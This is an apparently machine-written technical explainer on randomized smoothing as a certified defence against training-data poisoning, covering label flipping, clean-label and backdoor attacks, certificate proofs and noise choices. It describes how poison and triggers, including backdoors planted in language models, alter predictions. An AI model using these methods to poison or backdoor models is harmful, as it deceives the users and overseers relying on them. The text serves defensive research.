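# Randomized smoothing over training labels and the training process

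## Poisoned training data and the smoothing of test inputs

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that a classifier's prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed the input by less than a stated amount. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Researchers developed the technique for inputs that reach a classifier after training, such as a photograph of a road sign. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) then applied it to training data to defend against data poisoning.

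### Poisoning attacks

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It learns from a training set of example inputs, each labeled with its correct class. Data poisoning is an attack that alters training data to change the trained model's predictions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Opportunities for poisoning have grown since then because many classifiers learn from data that strangers supply or bots collect from the web.

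Label flipping is poisoning that changes training labels and leaves the inputs alone. For example, a spammer with accounts on a mail service can mark junk as legitimate until the filter lets a particular message through. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that flipping a small fraction of spam labels can significantly degrade a filter.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters training inputs, but every label still looks right to a human checker. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) chose a target image, such as a photograph of a fish, and imperceptibly changed the pixels of a dog photograph until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the fish. A person would still label the altered photograph "dog". When the network retrains with that photograph in the training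 set, its decision boundary shifts to put the photograph on the dog side. Because the fish's representation is so close, the network then classifies the fish as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues took a pretrained image network and retrained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the network misclassified the target every time. This was partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit any single picture. When they trained all the layers, the attack took about 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

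A backdoor attack teaches a model to give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger pattern appears in the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they bore a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. Their attacker was a contractor hired to train the network, who has more power than someone who can only add examples to a dataset, but both mainly use mislabelled training pictures that contain the trigger.

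Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger language models are no harder to poison. They planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. The share of the training text that an attacker must control therefore shrinks as the text grows.

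### Average error and single predictions

Some defences come with a guarantee about average test error. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied a defender who removes outliers and trains on the remaining data, and computed an approximate upper bound on the test loss that any attacker in a broad family could cause. For an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class, the paper certified an error of at most 7% on handwritten ones and sevens and at most 10% on dogs and fish after the attacker added 30% poisoned data. The bounds hold only if the dataset is large enough for training and test error to agree, and if removing outliers has little effect on what the model learns from clean data. When the defender instead had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error on ones and sevens to 40%.

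A guarantee about average error, however tight in practice, does not protect the particular email, loan application or parole decision that an attacker cares about. On a test set of 1,099 pictures, a 10% error bound that holds in full still allows 109 mistakes, and a targeted attacker needs only one. The attack by Shafahi and colleagues lowered overall test accuracy from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4. Steinhardt and colleagues stated explicitly that they addressed attacks on overall performance, not targeted ones.

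A pointwise certificate fills this gap by proving, for one test input, that the prediction is the same for every training set within a stated distance of the defender's. The certified radius is the largest distance for which the proof holds. The certificate is useful even if the defender's set already contains poison, because if the clean set lies within the radius, training on it would have produced the same prediction.

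The defender gets a guarantee that poisoning within the radius would not change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. As Rosenfeld (2020) puts it in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". A parole board could sensibly want this guarantee, since it rules out that somebody forced the outcome by tampering with the data within the radius, but it does not help a prisoner whose outcome the untampered model would have predicted wrongly.

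Certificates of this sort are usually conservative, but exact ones can be hard to compute. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding a test point's exact robustness to changed training labels is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A provable lower bound on the true radius is the practical alternative.

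### Measuring the size of a change

"Within a stated distance" needs a measure of distance, and four are common:

- The ℓ0 distance between two inputs is the number of coordinates in which they differ.
- The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference.

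Changing 100 of an image's pixel values by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces an image at ℓ0 distance 100, ℓ1 distance 10, ℓ2 distance 1 and ℓ∞ distance 0.1 from the original.

The natural measure of changes to training labels is ℓ0, which counts the flipped labels. Measuring changes to training inputs takes more than one number. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) limit both how many examples the attacker alters and how much each one may change.

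### Smoothing a test input

Randomized smoothing was first used against adversarial examples, which are test inputs that an attacker has changed very slightly, often invisibly, so that a trained network misclassifies them. Stronger attacks defeated most early defences. NIST lists randomized smoothing, adversarial training and formal verification as three classes of defence that have proved resilient. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced randomized smoothing using ideas from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues improved the guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the exact radius of the guarantee for Gaussian noise.

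Smoothing the test input turns any trained classifier *f*, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier *g*. For an input *x*, *g* outputs the class that *f* is most likely to predict when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each coordinate of *x*. The probability that *f* predicts this class under the noise is the class's vote share, *p*.

Now let an attacker shift *x* by some vector δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and *f* may vote differently on the new cloud. The defender knows nothing about the shape of *f* beyond the value of *p*, so the proof has to cover the worst possible *f*. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share of *p* around *x*, which one loses the most votes when the cloud moves by δ? Cohen and colleagues showed, with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, that it is a classifier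 with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier the winning class keeps a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the shift and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two classes, the winner still wins as long as this share exceeds one half, which is the case whenever

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16, because 99% of a standard normal distribution lies below 2.326. A shift of length 1.0 could lower the vote share to 0.63 at worst. A shift of length 1.16 could lower it to one half, so the guarantee covers only shorter shifts.

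This result holds for any function *f*, however large or badly behaved, so it scales to networks that other proof methods cannot handle. It is also tight, meaning that for any shift longer than the radius, some base classifier with the same vote share has a smoothed prediction that changes. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about *f* than its vote share.

### Estimating the vote share

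For a neural network nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the defender estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate winner.
2. Classify a much larger fresh batch, 100,000 copies, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute from that count a lower bound on *p* that holds with probability at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.001.
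4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(*p*), with the bound in place of *p*. Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses a fresh batch because a class may win the small first vote partly by luck, and reusing the same draws to measure its share would then overestimate it. With more than two classes, the procedure counts all the losing votes as votes for a single rival. This reduces the general case to the two-class formula, and it can shrink the radius but never enlarge it.

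The third step uses the standard Clopper–Pearson interval, introduced in 1934. If each noisy copy votes for the candidate with probability *p*, the number of votes *k* out of *n* follows a binomial distribution. The one-sided lower bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of *k* or more votes is exactly α; for any smaller *p*, that probability is below α. The result is a Monte Carlo certificate. The procedure has at most an α chance, here one in a thousand, of returning a radius within which the prediction can change.

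The certified radius depends heavily on the number of votes. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, a candidate that wins exactly 99% of the votes has a certified radius of about 0.67 with 100 votes, 0.99 with 1,000, and 1.145 with 100,000, which is close to the ideal 1.16. Even a unanimous vote limits the radius, because *n* votes out of *n* only give a lower bound of α^(1/*n*) on *p*. For 100,000 votes, the maximum radius is about 3.8σ.

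### Certified accuracy

A classifier that always gives the same answer has an infinite certified radius but is useless, so the standard measure combines robustness with correctness. Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the fraction of test inputs that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*. It is an average over a test set, but each input counted as a success has its own proof of robustness.

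Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a base classifier that had trained on images with the same level of noise:

| Noise σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

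Each row, read from left to right, shows certified accuracy as the radius increases. It starts at the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy and never rises, since an input certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at 0.5. In the middle row, 37% of the images are both correctly classified and safe from any change of Euclidean length below 1.0. The classifier fails on another 43% without any attack, and it gets the remaining 20% right but cannot certify them at that radius. Certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero between 1.5 and 2.0 because, for σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote can certify a radius of only about 1.9. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy at small radii, so the rows cross and no single σ is best at every radius.

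A missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. Cohen and colleagues attacked images that they had certified at some radius *R*, and changed the prediction within 1.5*R* in 17% of cases and within 2*R* in 53%. Failed attacks do not prove robustness, but these figures suggest that many predictions are robust beyond their certified radius.

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen a good deal since 2019. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) clean each noisy image with a diffusion model before a stronger classifier votes on it, and they train that classifier on the cleaning model's worst errors. They report 64% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and 29% at radius 3.0, up from 37% and 12% in 2019. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so either figure could be off by several points, but the gains are far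 larger. The radius formula is the same, and the gains came entirely from base classifiers that vote more consistently under noise.

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Each of those votes is only one pass through a trained network, but adding noise to the training set requires training a new model for each vote, unless the defender finds a shortcut.

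## Treating training and prediction as one function

The proof by Cohen and colleagues holds for any function that takes a list of numbers and returns a class. In their experiments, the function was a trained network and the numbers were the pixels of a photograph. In early 2020, three groups independently saw that the function could also include training. Such a function takes a training set and a test input, trains a model on the set, and returns the class the model predicts for the input.

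Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that smoothing does not require a classifier, since the theory covers any function with two possible outputs. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) joins the training inputs, the training labels and the test input into one vector and smooths over all of it. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a general condition for noise on the training set and the test input together.

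In RAB's notation, *h*(*x*, *D*) is the class that a model predicts for the test input *x* after the base learner trains it on the dataset *D*. The smoothed classifier *g*(*x*, *D*) returns the class that *h* is most likely to return when random noise alters *D*. The defender estimates the vote share *p* by making many noisy copies of *D*, training a model on each copy and counting the models' predictions for *x*.

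In the proof, a whole dataset is a single point in a high-dimensional space. The 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, form one vector of about 47 million pixel values. Poisoning the data moves this vector, just as an adversarial perturbation moves the vector of a single image.

The defender adds noise to whatever the attacker might change. Adding noise only to the test input is the original randomized smoothing method, and adding noise to the training labels protects against label flipping. A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input, which carries the trigger, so Wang and colleagues added noise to the training images, their labels and the test image.

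Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 black-and-white MNIST images of ones and sevens, training 10,000 small networks on noisy copies that kept each pixel and label with probability 0.9. Certified accuracy was 36% against an attacker who could change any two of the roughly 79,000 pixels and labels. This is poor, since a classifier that always answers "one" would score about 50% however many pixels and labels the attacker changed. They concluded that the approach worked in theory but that existing kinds of noise had limited effectiveness.

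### A general definition of a smoothing guarantee

Rosenfeld and colleagues defined a smoothing guarantee in a form that covers any kind of noise. Let μ be the distribution of noisy data around the defender's dataset, and let ρ be the distribution around some other dataset. Let φ be any function that returns 0 or 1, and let *p* be the winning output's share of the votes under μ. A guarantee consists of a distance *d* between distributions and a tolerance *f*, chosen so that for every φ the winner is the same under μ and ρ whenever

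*d*(μ, ρ) ≤ *f*(*p*).

The tolerance grows with *p*, because it takes a larger change to overturn a lopsided vote than a close one. For Gaussian noise, *d* is ‖δ‖/σ and *f*(*p*) is Φ⁻¹(*p*), which gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues with both sides divided by σ.

A generic version by Dvijotham and colleagues works for any pair of noise distributions. Its distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and its tolerance is −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)). Rose and Oprea later used the f-divergences, a family that includes Kullback–Leibler, to combine several kinds of noise.

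The generic version can be loose. For Gaussian noise the divergence is ‖δ‖²/2σ², so with σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99 the generic version certifies a radius of 0.90, whereas the exact Gaussian formula certifies 1.16. The exact formula comes from finding the worst case for Gaussian noise specifically.

### The worst function consistent with the votes

The proof treats certification as a hypothesis testing problem. Suppose an observer sees one noisy dataset and has to guess whether it came from the defender's set *D* or another set *D*′. The observer can make a false alarm (type I error) by guessing *D*′ when the truth is *D*, or a miss (type II error) by guessing *D* when the truth is *D*′.

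If *D* and *D*′ are close and the noise is strong, no observer can reliably tell which of them a noisy dataset came from. Let β\*(*a*) be the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve with a false-alarm rate of at most *a*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that achieves it computes the ratio of the noisy dataset's probability under *D*′ to its probability under *D*, and answers *D*′ when the ratio exceeds a threshold. When the ratio equals the threshold, the test may have to answer at random.

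Any base learner can serve as the observer. Let A be the winning class, with a vote share of at least *p*A, and let no other class have a share above *p*B. A vote for A counts as the answer *D*, and any other vote counts as *D*′. The false-alarm rate is then at most 1 − *p*A, and the miss rate is A's vote share if the defender had trained on *D*′. By the lemma, this share is at least β\*(1 − *p*A).

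The same reasoning limits the other classes. Take any class B and read a vote for it as the answer *D*′. The false-alarm rate is at most *p*B, so the miss rate is at least β\*(*p*B), and B's share under *D*′ is at most 1 − β\*(*p*B). Class A is therefore certain to win under *D*′ if

β\*(1 − *p*A) + β\*(*p*B) > 1.

This is the condition in Theorem 1 of RAB. With two classes, it requires β\*(1 − *p*A) to exceed one half. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) write the same problem as a minimisation over all tests consistent with the vote share and all datasets within the stated distance.

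A small example shows how the worst function arises. Suppose there are two classes, the noise flips each training label independently with probability 0.1, and *D* and *D*′ differ only in the label of example 17. That example has its label from *D* in 90% of the noisy copies of *D*, but in only 10% of the noisy copies of *D*′. The noisy copies of the two sets otherwise have the same distribution.

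The function that loses the most votes for A votes for A on the noisy copies that are common under *D* and rare under *D*′. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust model in the same way. If *p* = 0.95, this function first votes for A on every copy in which label 17 has its value from *D*. These copies make up 0.90 of the total under *D* but only 0.10 under *D*′. The remaining 0.05 must come from the other copies, which make up 0.10 of the total under *D* and 0.90 under *D*′. The function therefore votes for A on half of them, which adds 0.45 under *D*′. A's share under *D*′ is then 0.55, so A still wins and the certificate holds. If *p* = 0.94, the same calculation gives 0.46 and the certificate fails.

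The condition cannot hold unless the noise can turn *D* and *D*′ into the same noisy dataset. Weber and colleagues give the example of noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts a value by more than 1, the ranges of noisy values no longer overlap, so anyone who sees the noisy dataset can tell whether it came from *D* or *D*′, and β\* is zero. Gaussian noise has no such cutoff, but a large shift still makes β\* very small.

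As with test inputs, the proof works for any base learner. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property of smoothing. It is even more useful for training, because nobody has a usable formula for how a deep network's prediction depends on 47 million training pixels.

### What the tightness result means

Theorem 2 of RAB proves that the condition is tight, as the Gaussian radius is. If a dataset *D*′ violates the condition, some function with the same vote shares at *D* has a different smoothed prediction at *D*′. The theorem requires *p*A and *p*B to be possible vote shares, which means that they add up to at most 1 and that the other classes can take the remaining votes without any of those classes exceeding *p*B.

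In the example with *p* = 0.94, the function that loses the vote predicts A whenever label 17 has its value from *D*, and in 40% of the other cases. A defender who knows only the vote share cannot rule this function out, so no valid method can certify the prediction from that information alone. Rose and Oprea call such certificates "information-limited".

Theorem 2 does not prove that an attack exists against the learner the defender uses. Few real learners would let one label out of thousands determine nearly every vote. A five-nearest-neighbor classifier, for instance, ignores label 17 unless example 17 is one of the five nearest. For such a learner, the true radius may be much larger than the certified one. Rose and Oprea acknowledge that their method uses no properties of the dataset or the base learner, and suggest that doing so could give stronger certificates.

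More measurements can also narrow down the possible functions. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes measuring vote shares under several noise distributions while using only one of them to make the prediction. Each additional vote share rules out some functions, so the bound is never worse than the one from a single share. The proposal was for test inputs, where an extra measurement takes more passes through a trained network. For training data, each new noise distribution would ordinarily require training another batch of models.

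### A radius around the received data

A certificate computed from poisoned data still covers the clean dataset if that dataset lies within the radius, because the proof compares two datasets and does not depend on which one is clean. Weber and colleagues state their result for Gaussian noise in this direction, using vote shares from the backdoored dataset to draw a conclusion about the dataset without the backdoor patterns.

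Suppose a mail service trains on 10,000 labeled messages and certifies that one prediction survives any 12 label flips. If a spammer flipped nine labels before the service received them, the clean labels are within 12 flips of the received ones, so the spammer did not change this prediction. If the spammer flipped 20, the certificate still holds for every set of labels within 12 flips, but the clean labels are not among them. The spammer may then have changed the prediction, and may even have made the vote lopsided enough to give the wrong class a large certified radius.

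The service cannot determine from the calculation which case it is in, so it needs a separate reason to believe the attack was small, such as a limit on how many accounts one spammer could plausibly control.

Researchers who evaluate a defence can also measure the radius around a clean benchmark. This radius shows how much poison an attacker could add later without changing the prediction. It can differ from the radius around the received set because the vote shares at the two datasets can differ. In the example with nine flips, the radius at the clean set is at least three, since any set within three flips of it is within 12 flips of the received set.

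Certified predictions can be wrong. Weber and colleagues reported both the share of predictions they could certify and the share that were also correct. In one test on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, 94% of predictions had a certified radius of at least 0.05, but only 56% were both certified and correct. Another 38% were certified but wrong, and no change to the training inputs within that radius would have corrected them.

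The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier would have given the same answer if it had been trained on the clean set, but an ordinary model, trained once on the clean set without noise, might have given a different one. If the noise makes the base learner less accurate, the defender loses that accuracy whether or not anyone attacks.

For backdoors, the RAB guarantee compares the predictions that two training sets produce on the same test input, which contains the trigger in both cases. If a sticker covers part of a stop sign, the certificate can rule out that poisoned training pictures caused a mistake, but not that the sticker would have confused a model trained on clean pictures.

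### Conditions for a valid certificate

The noise has to be independent of the attack, so an attacker may know the learning algorithm and the noise distribution but not the random draws when choosing how to alter the data. An attacker who knew which noise the defender would add to each of 1,000 copies could tailor the poison to those copies, and the vote count would no longer be a fair estimate of *p*. A defender can prevent this by drawing the noise from a secret source after the data arrive.

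The amount of noise must not depend on the protected data either. Cohen and colleagues use the same σ for every input, and their proof relies on this because it assumes that the attack shifts the noise distribution without changing its shape. If a defender sets σ from the spread of the received data, an attacker who alters that data can influence σ.

Training usually involves randomness of its own, such as the initial weights of the network and the order of the examples. There are two sound ways to deal with it:

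- The defender can fix the random seed, which makes *h* a deterministic function of the data, as Weber and colleagues define it.
- The defender can draw a new seed for every model, so that *p* becomes an average over seeds as well as over noise. Rose and Oprea do this in their definition, and *UniCR* (2022) states the Neyman–Pearson lemma for any "random or deterministic function".

The defender must not look at the votes and retrain the models that seem wrong. The defender may use an automatic rule to restart failed runs if it applies to every noisy copy in the same way, because the rule is then part of the function.

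Weber and colleagues also added noise to the test images, because their models were trained on noisy images and did badly on noise-free ones. They generated this noise from a hash of the trained model file, a short code computed from the file's contents, so the same model always gets the same test noise and *h* stays deterministic.

Ordinary random seeds cannot replace the smoothing noise, because nobody can calculate how well they hide the difference between two datasets. This calculation is possible for the noise that some training algorithms add, such as DP-SGD, a form of stochastic gradient descent that clips the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to them. Saxena and colleagues use DP-SGD's noise in place of noise on the data.

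The defender must also add the noise before processing the protected part of the data. Suppose a defender first divides all pixel values by the largest value in the dataset. An attacker who inserts one extremely bright pixel then changes every picture, and the rescaled dataset may change by much more than the stated distance. Rescaling after adding the noise is harmless because it is then part of the function. The defender may also remove outliers or tune settings after adding the noise, as long as the procedure runs separately on each noisy copy.

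This restriction applies only to what the attacker can change. Against label flipping, the defender may process the training inputs freely, and Rosenfeld and colleagues used features learned without the labels. They warned that learning features from poisoned labels could degrade performance. Doing so would also invalidate the proof, because the attacker could then influence the function through the features, which the noise does not cover.

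Their own method has a small gap of this kind. It uses a regularisation setting to keep the weights of a linear model from growing too large. The formula for this setting includes an error estimate computed from the received labels, so flipping a label changes the estimate slightly, which in turn changes the function that the proof treats as fixed. A few flips would probably have very little effect, and a defender can close the gap by choosing the setting in advance.

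Certifying many test inputs raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. The same trained models can vote on every input, but each Monte Carlo certificate has its own probability α of failing. Wang and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability evenly among the test inputs, so that all the certificates hold simultaneously with the stated confidence. With 1,000 unanimous votes, dividing α = 0.001 among 1,000 test inputs lowers the bound on *p* only slightly, from 0.993 to 0.986.

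## How many flipped labels a vote can withstand

In the example of training label 17, the noise flipped each label with probability 0.1. A vote share of 0.95 was enough to protect the prediction from one flipped label, but 0.94 was not. The same reasoning gives the exact cutoff for any number of flips and any amount of noise.

### Noise on binary labels

Suppose every training example has one of two labels. To make a noisy copy of the training set, the defender flips each label independently with probability *q*, between 0 and ½, and leaves the inputs unchanged. Survey researchers call this randomized response and use it to get honest answers to sensitive questions.

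Let *D*′ be a set of labels that differs from the defender's set *D* in exactly *r* places. As in the example, only these *r* disputed labels can give an observer evidence about which set the defender started from.

The calculation therefore doesn't depend on the size of the training set. At *q* = 0.1, a vote share of 0.95 certifies only one flip, whether there are 100 labels or a million. A larger training set can still help indirectly, because predictions may then rest on more examples and the votes may become more lopsided.

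### A closed-form limit

Take one disputed label that is 1 in *D* and 0 in *D*′. It appears as a 1 in a noisy copy of *D* with probability 1 − *q*, and in a noisy copy of *D*′ with probability *q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

(1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*) + *q* ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = (1 − 2*q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*).

Divergences of independent noise add up, so for *r* disputed labels the total is

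*r*(1 − 2*q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*).

Rosenfeld and colleagues put this into the generic guarantee of Dvijotham and colleagues, which tolerates a divergence of up to −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)). The prediction is then safe from *r* flips whenever

*r* ≤ −ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln((1 − *q*)/*q*)).

With *q* = 0.1, each flip adds 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.758, to the divergence. A vote share of 0.99 allows a divergence of at most 1.614, which is too small to certify even one flip. Certifying one flip requires a share of 0.9925.

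### The tight bound

The example of label 17 needed a share of only about 0.944, so the closed form requires a larger share than necessary. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact calculation for test inputs made of discrete values, such as black-and-white pixels. The calculation sorts all possible noisy outcomes into groups in which the ratio between the two probabilities is constant. The worst function votes for the winning class A on these groups in order, starting with the group most typical of *D*, until it has used up the vote share *p*.

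For binary labels, each group contains the outcomes in which the noise, starting from *D*, flips *k* of the *r* disputed labels. The group's probability under *D* is the binomial probability of *k* flips in *r* tries. To reach the same outcome from *D*′, the noise has to flip the other *r* − *k* disputed labels. The outcome is therefore ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(*r* − 2*k*) times as likely under *D* as under *D*′, and this ratio falls as *k* rises.

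With two disputed labels and *q* = 0.1 there are three groups:

| Disputed labels flipped from *D* | Probability under *D* | Probability under *D*′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The worst function votes for A throughout the first two groups, which gives A a share of 0.99 under *D* but only 0.19 under *D*′. To bring A to one half under *D*′, it must also vote for A on 38% of the last group, which adds 0.31 under *D*′ and 0.0038 under *D*. A vote share above 0.9938 under *D* therefore certifies the prediction against two flips.

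There is a shortcut for small *r*. For A to lose, the votes against A must make up at least half of the total under *D*′. The worst function places them where they are rarest under *D*, which is in the group where the noise has flipped every disputed label. That group has probability (1 − *q*)^*r* under *D*′. As long as this is at least one half, the certificate holds whenever

*p* > 1 − ½(*q*/(1 − *q*))^*r*.

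At *q* = 0.1 this formula is exact for up to six flips, and the share of votes against A must shrink by a factor of nine for each further flip. The closed form requires it to shrink much faster:

| Flips | Tight bound: *p* above | Votes against A | Closed form: *p* at least | Votes against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9444 | under 1 in 18 | 0.9925 | about 1 in 134 |
| 2 | 0.9938 | under 1 in 162 | 0.99978 | about 1 in 4,500 |
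| 3 | 0.9993 | under 1 in 1,458 | 0.999993 | about 1 in 152,000 |

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at *q* = 0.4 the tight bound certified about twice as many flips as the closed form for the same vote share. The gap is similar at other settings. With *q* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.99, for example, the closed form certifies four flips and the tight bound seven.

Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, explains the factor of two. If an observer may miss *D*′ half the time, the lowest possible false-alarm rate shrinks roughly like e^(−divergence) as the number of disputed labels grows. The tight bound requires votes against A to be about that rare, while the closed form requires them to be rarer than about ¼e^(−2 × divergence). A given vote share therefore covers only about half as much divergence under the closed form.

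The tight bound used to be slow to compute. Lee and colleagues grouped outcomes by changes across the whole input, which gave up to (*d* + 1)² groups for *d* coordinates, and one calculation for ImageNet-sized images took about four days. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) counts changes only on the disputed coordinates, as above, which leaves *r* + 1 groups for binary data. Its method gave the same certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2.5 milliseconds. The thresholds can also be computed in advance, because they depend only on *q* and *r*.

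Even a tight bound can be far too cautious for a particular classifier. Lee and colleagues tested every possible change of one or two pixels on black-and-white digits. Their certificates covered 92.1% of test digits against one changed pixel, though 95.4% actually withstood it. For two changed pixels, the certificates covered 77.4%, though 92.6% withstood the change.

Using knowledge of the learner can close some of this gap. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) criticise existing ensemble methods, including smoothing, for treating the base learner as a black box. They instead compute exact label-flipping certificates for neural networks, and apply these to ensembles that train one model on each separate part of the training set. On CIFAR-10, they certified up to 26.5% more flips for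 the median test image than the black-box method, with a hundredth as many parts.

### Choosing the amount of noise

Raising *q* makes *D* and *D*′ harder to tell apart, which lowers the vote share required for a certificate. Under the tight bound, certifying against one flip requires a share of 0.995 at *q* = 0.01, 0.944 at *q* = 0.1 and 0.667 at *q* = 0.4. Certifying against ten flips at *q* = 0.4 requires 0.893, which is less than the share required for one flip at *q* = 0.1.

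However, more noise also makes the training labels worse, so the models disagree more and *p* falls. At *q* = 0 there is no protection. At *q* = ½ every label is a coin toss, so neither an attacker nor the real labels can influence the models.

A very simple learner shows both effects. Suppose it predicts the majority label among the five training examples nearest to the test input, and all five have the same label. The true radius of the smoothed prediction is two flips for any *q* above 0 and below ½, since a third flip would reverse the majority. The tight bound gives:

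| *q* | Vote share *p* | Needed for one flip | Needed for two flips | Flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99999 | 0.99495 | 0.99995 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.9914 | 0.9444 | 0.9938 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.683 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.5187 | 0.5196 | 0.5200 | 0 |

Extra noise hurts this learner overall because the vote share falls faster than the requirement. But the top row requires the defender to prove that *p* exceeds 0.99995. Rosenfeld and colleagues can prove shares this high for linear models because they calculate a bound on *p* instead of sampling. A defender who samples can prove a share of only about 0.993 from a unanimous vote of 1,000 models. That share certifies no flips at *q* = 0.01 and one at *q* = 0.1. At *q* = 0.4 it would certify at least 22, if models trained on such noisy labels still agreed unanimously.

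The best *q* depends on how *p* is obtained and on how much label noise the learner can tolerate. The vote can stay lopsided under heavy noise if the prediction rests on hundreds of consistent examples, but not if it rests on a handful.

A single *q* also works badly when one class is rare. Suppose a bank has 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are fraudulent. After 10% of the labels are flipped, about 90 real frauds and 990 legitimate transactions are labeled "fraud". Bojchevski and colleagues found the same problem in graphs, where most possible links are absent and even 1% noise adds far more false links than there are real ones.

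One solution is to flip ones and zeros at different rates and certify additions and deletions separately. The noise then depends on the protected data, but the proof allows for this by counting the two kinds of change separately. For the word lists attached to papers in a citation network, uniform noise gave an average maximum certified radius of about two changes, while uneven noise gave about ten deletions or three additions. The same mathematics would apply to training labels.

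### Why noise on labels does more damage than noise on inputs

*q* cannot be very high in practice because label noise is unusually harmful to learning. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that label noise is generally considered more harmful than input noise. Rose and Oprea call it "especially destructive" because the label is the learner's only supervision.

A handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels. If noise corrupts a tenth of them, the rest still show the shape, and the label still identifies the digit. Flipping the label makes the whole image an example of the wrong class, and the learner can correct the mistake only by comparing the image with other examples.

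If the two classes are equally common, a label flipped with probability *q* = 0.1 keeps 53% of its information about the original label, as measured by mutual information. At *q* = 0.4 it keeps only 3%.

Rose and Oprea saw this effect when they added label noise to bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. When each true label had a 90% chance of being kept, adding noise improved on plain bagging only for datasets with two classes. It did not help on the ten-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

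### More than two classes

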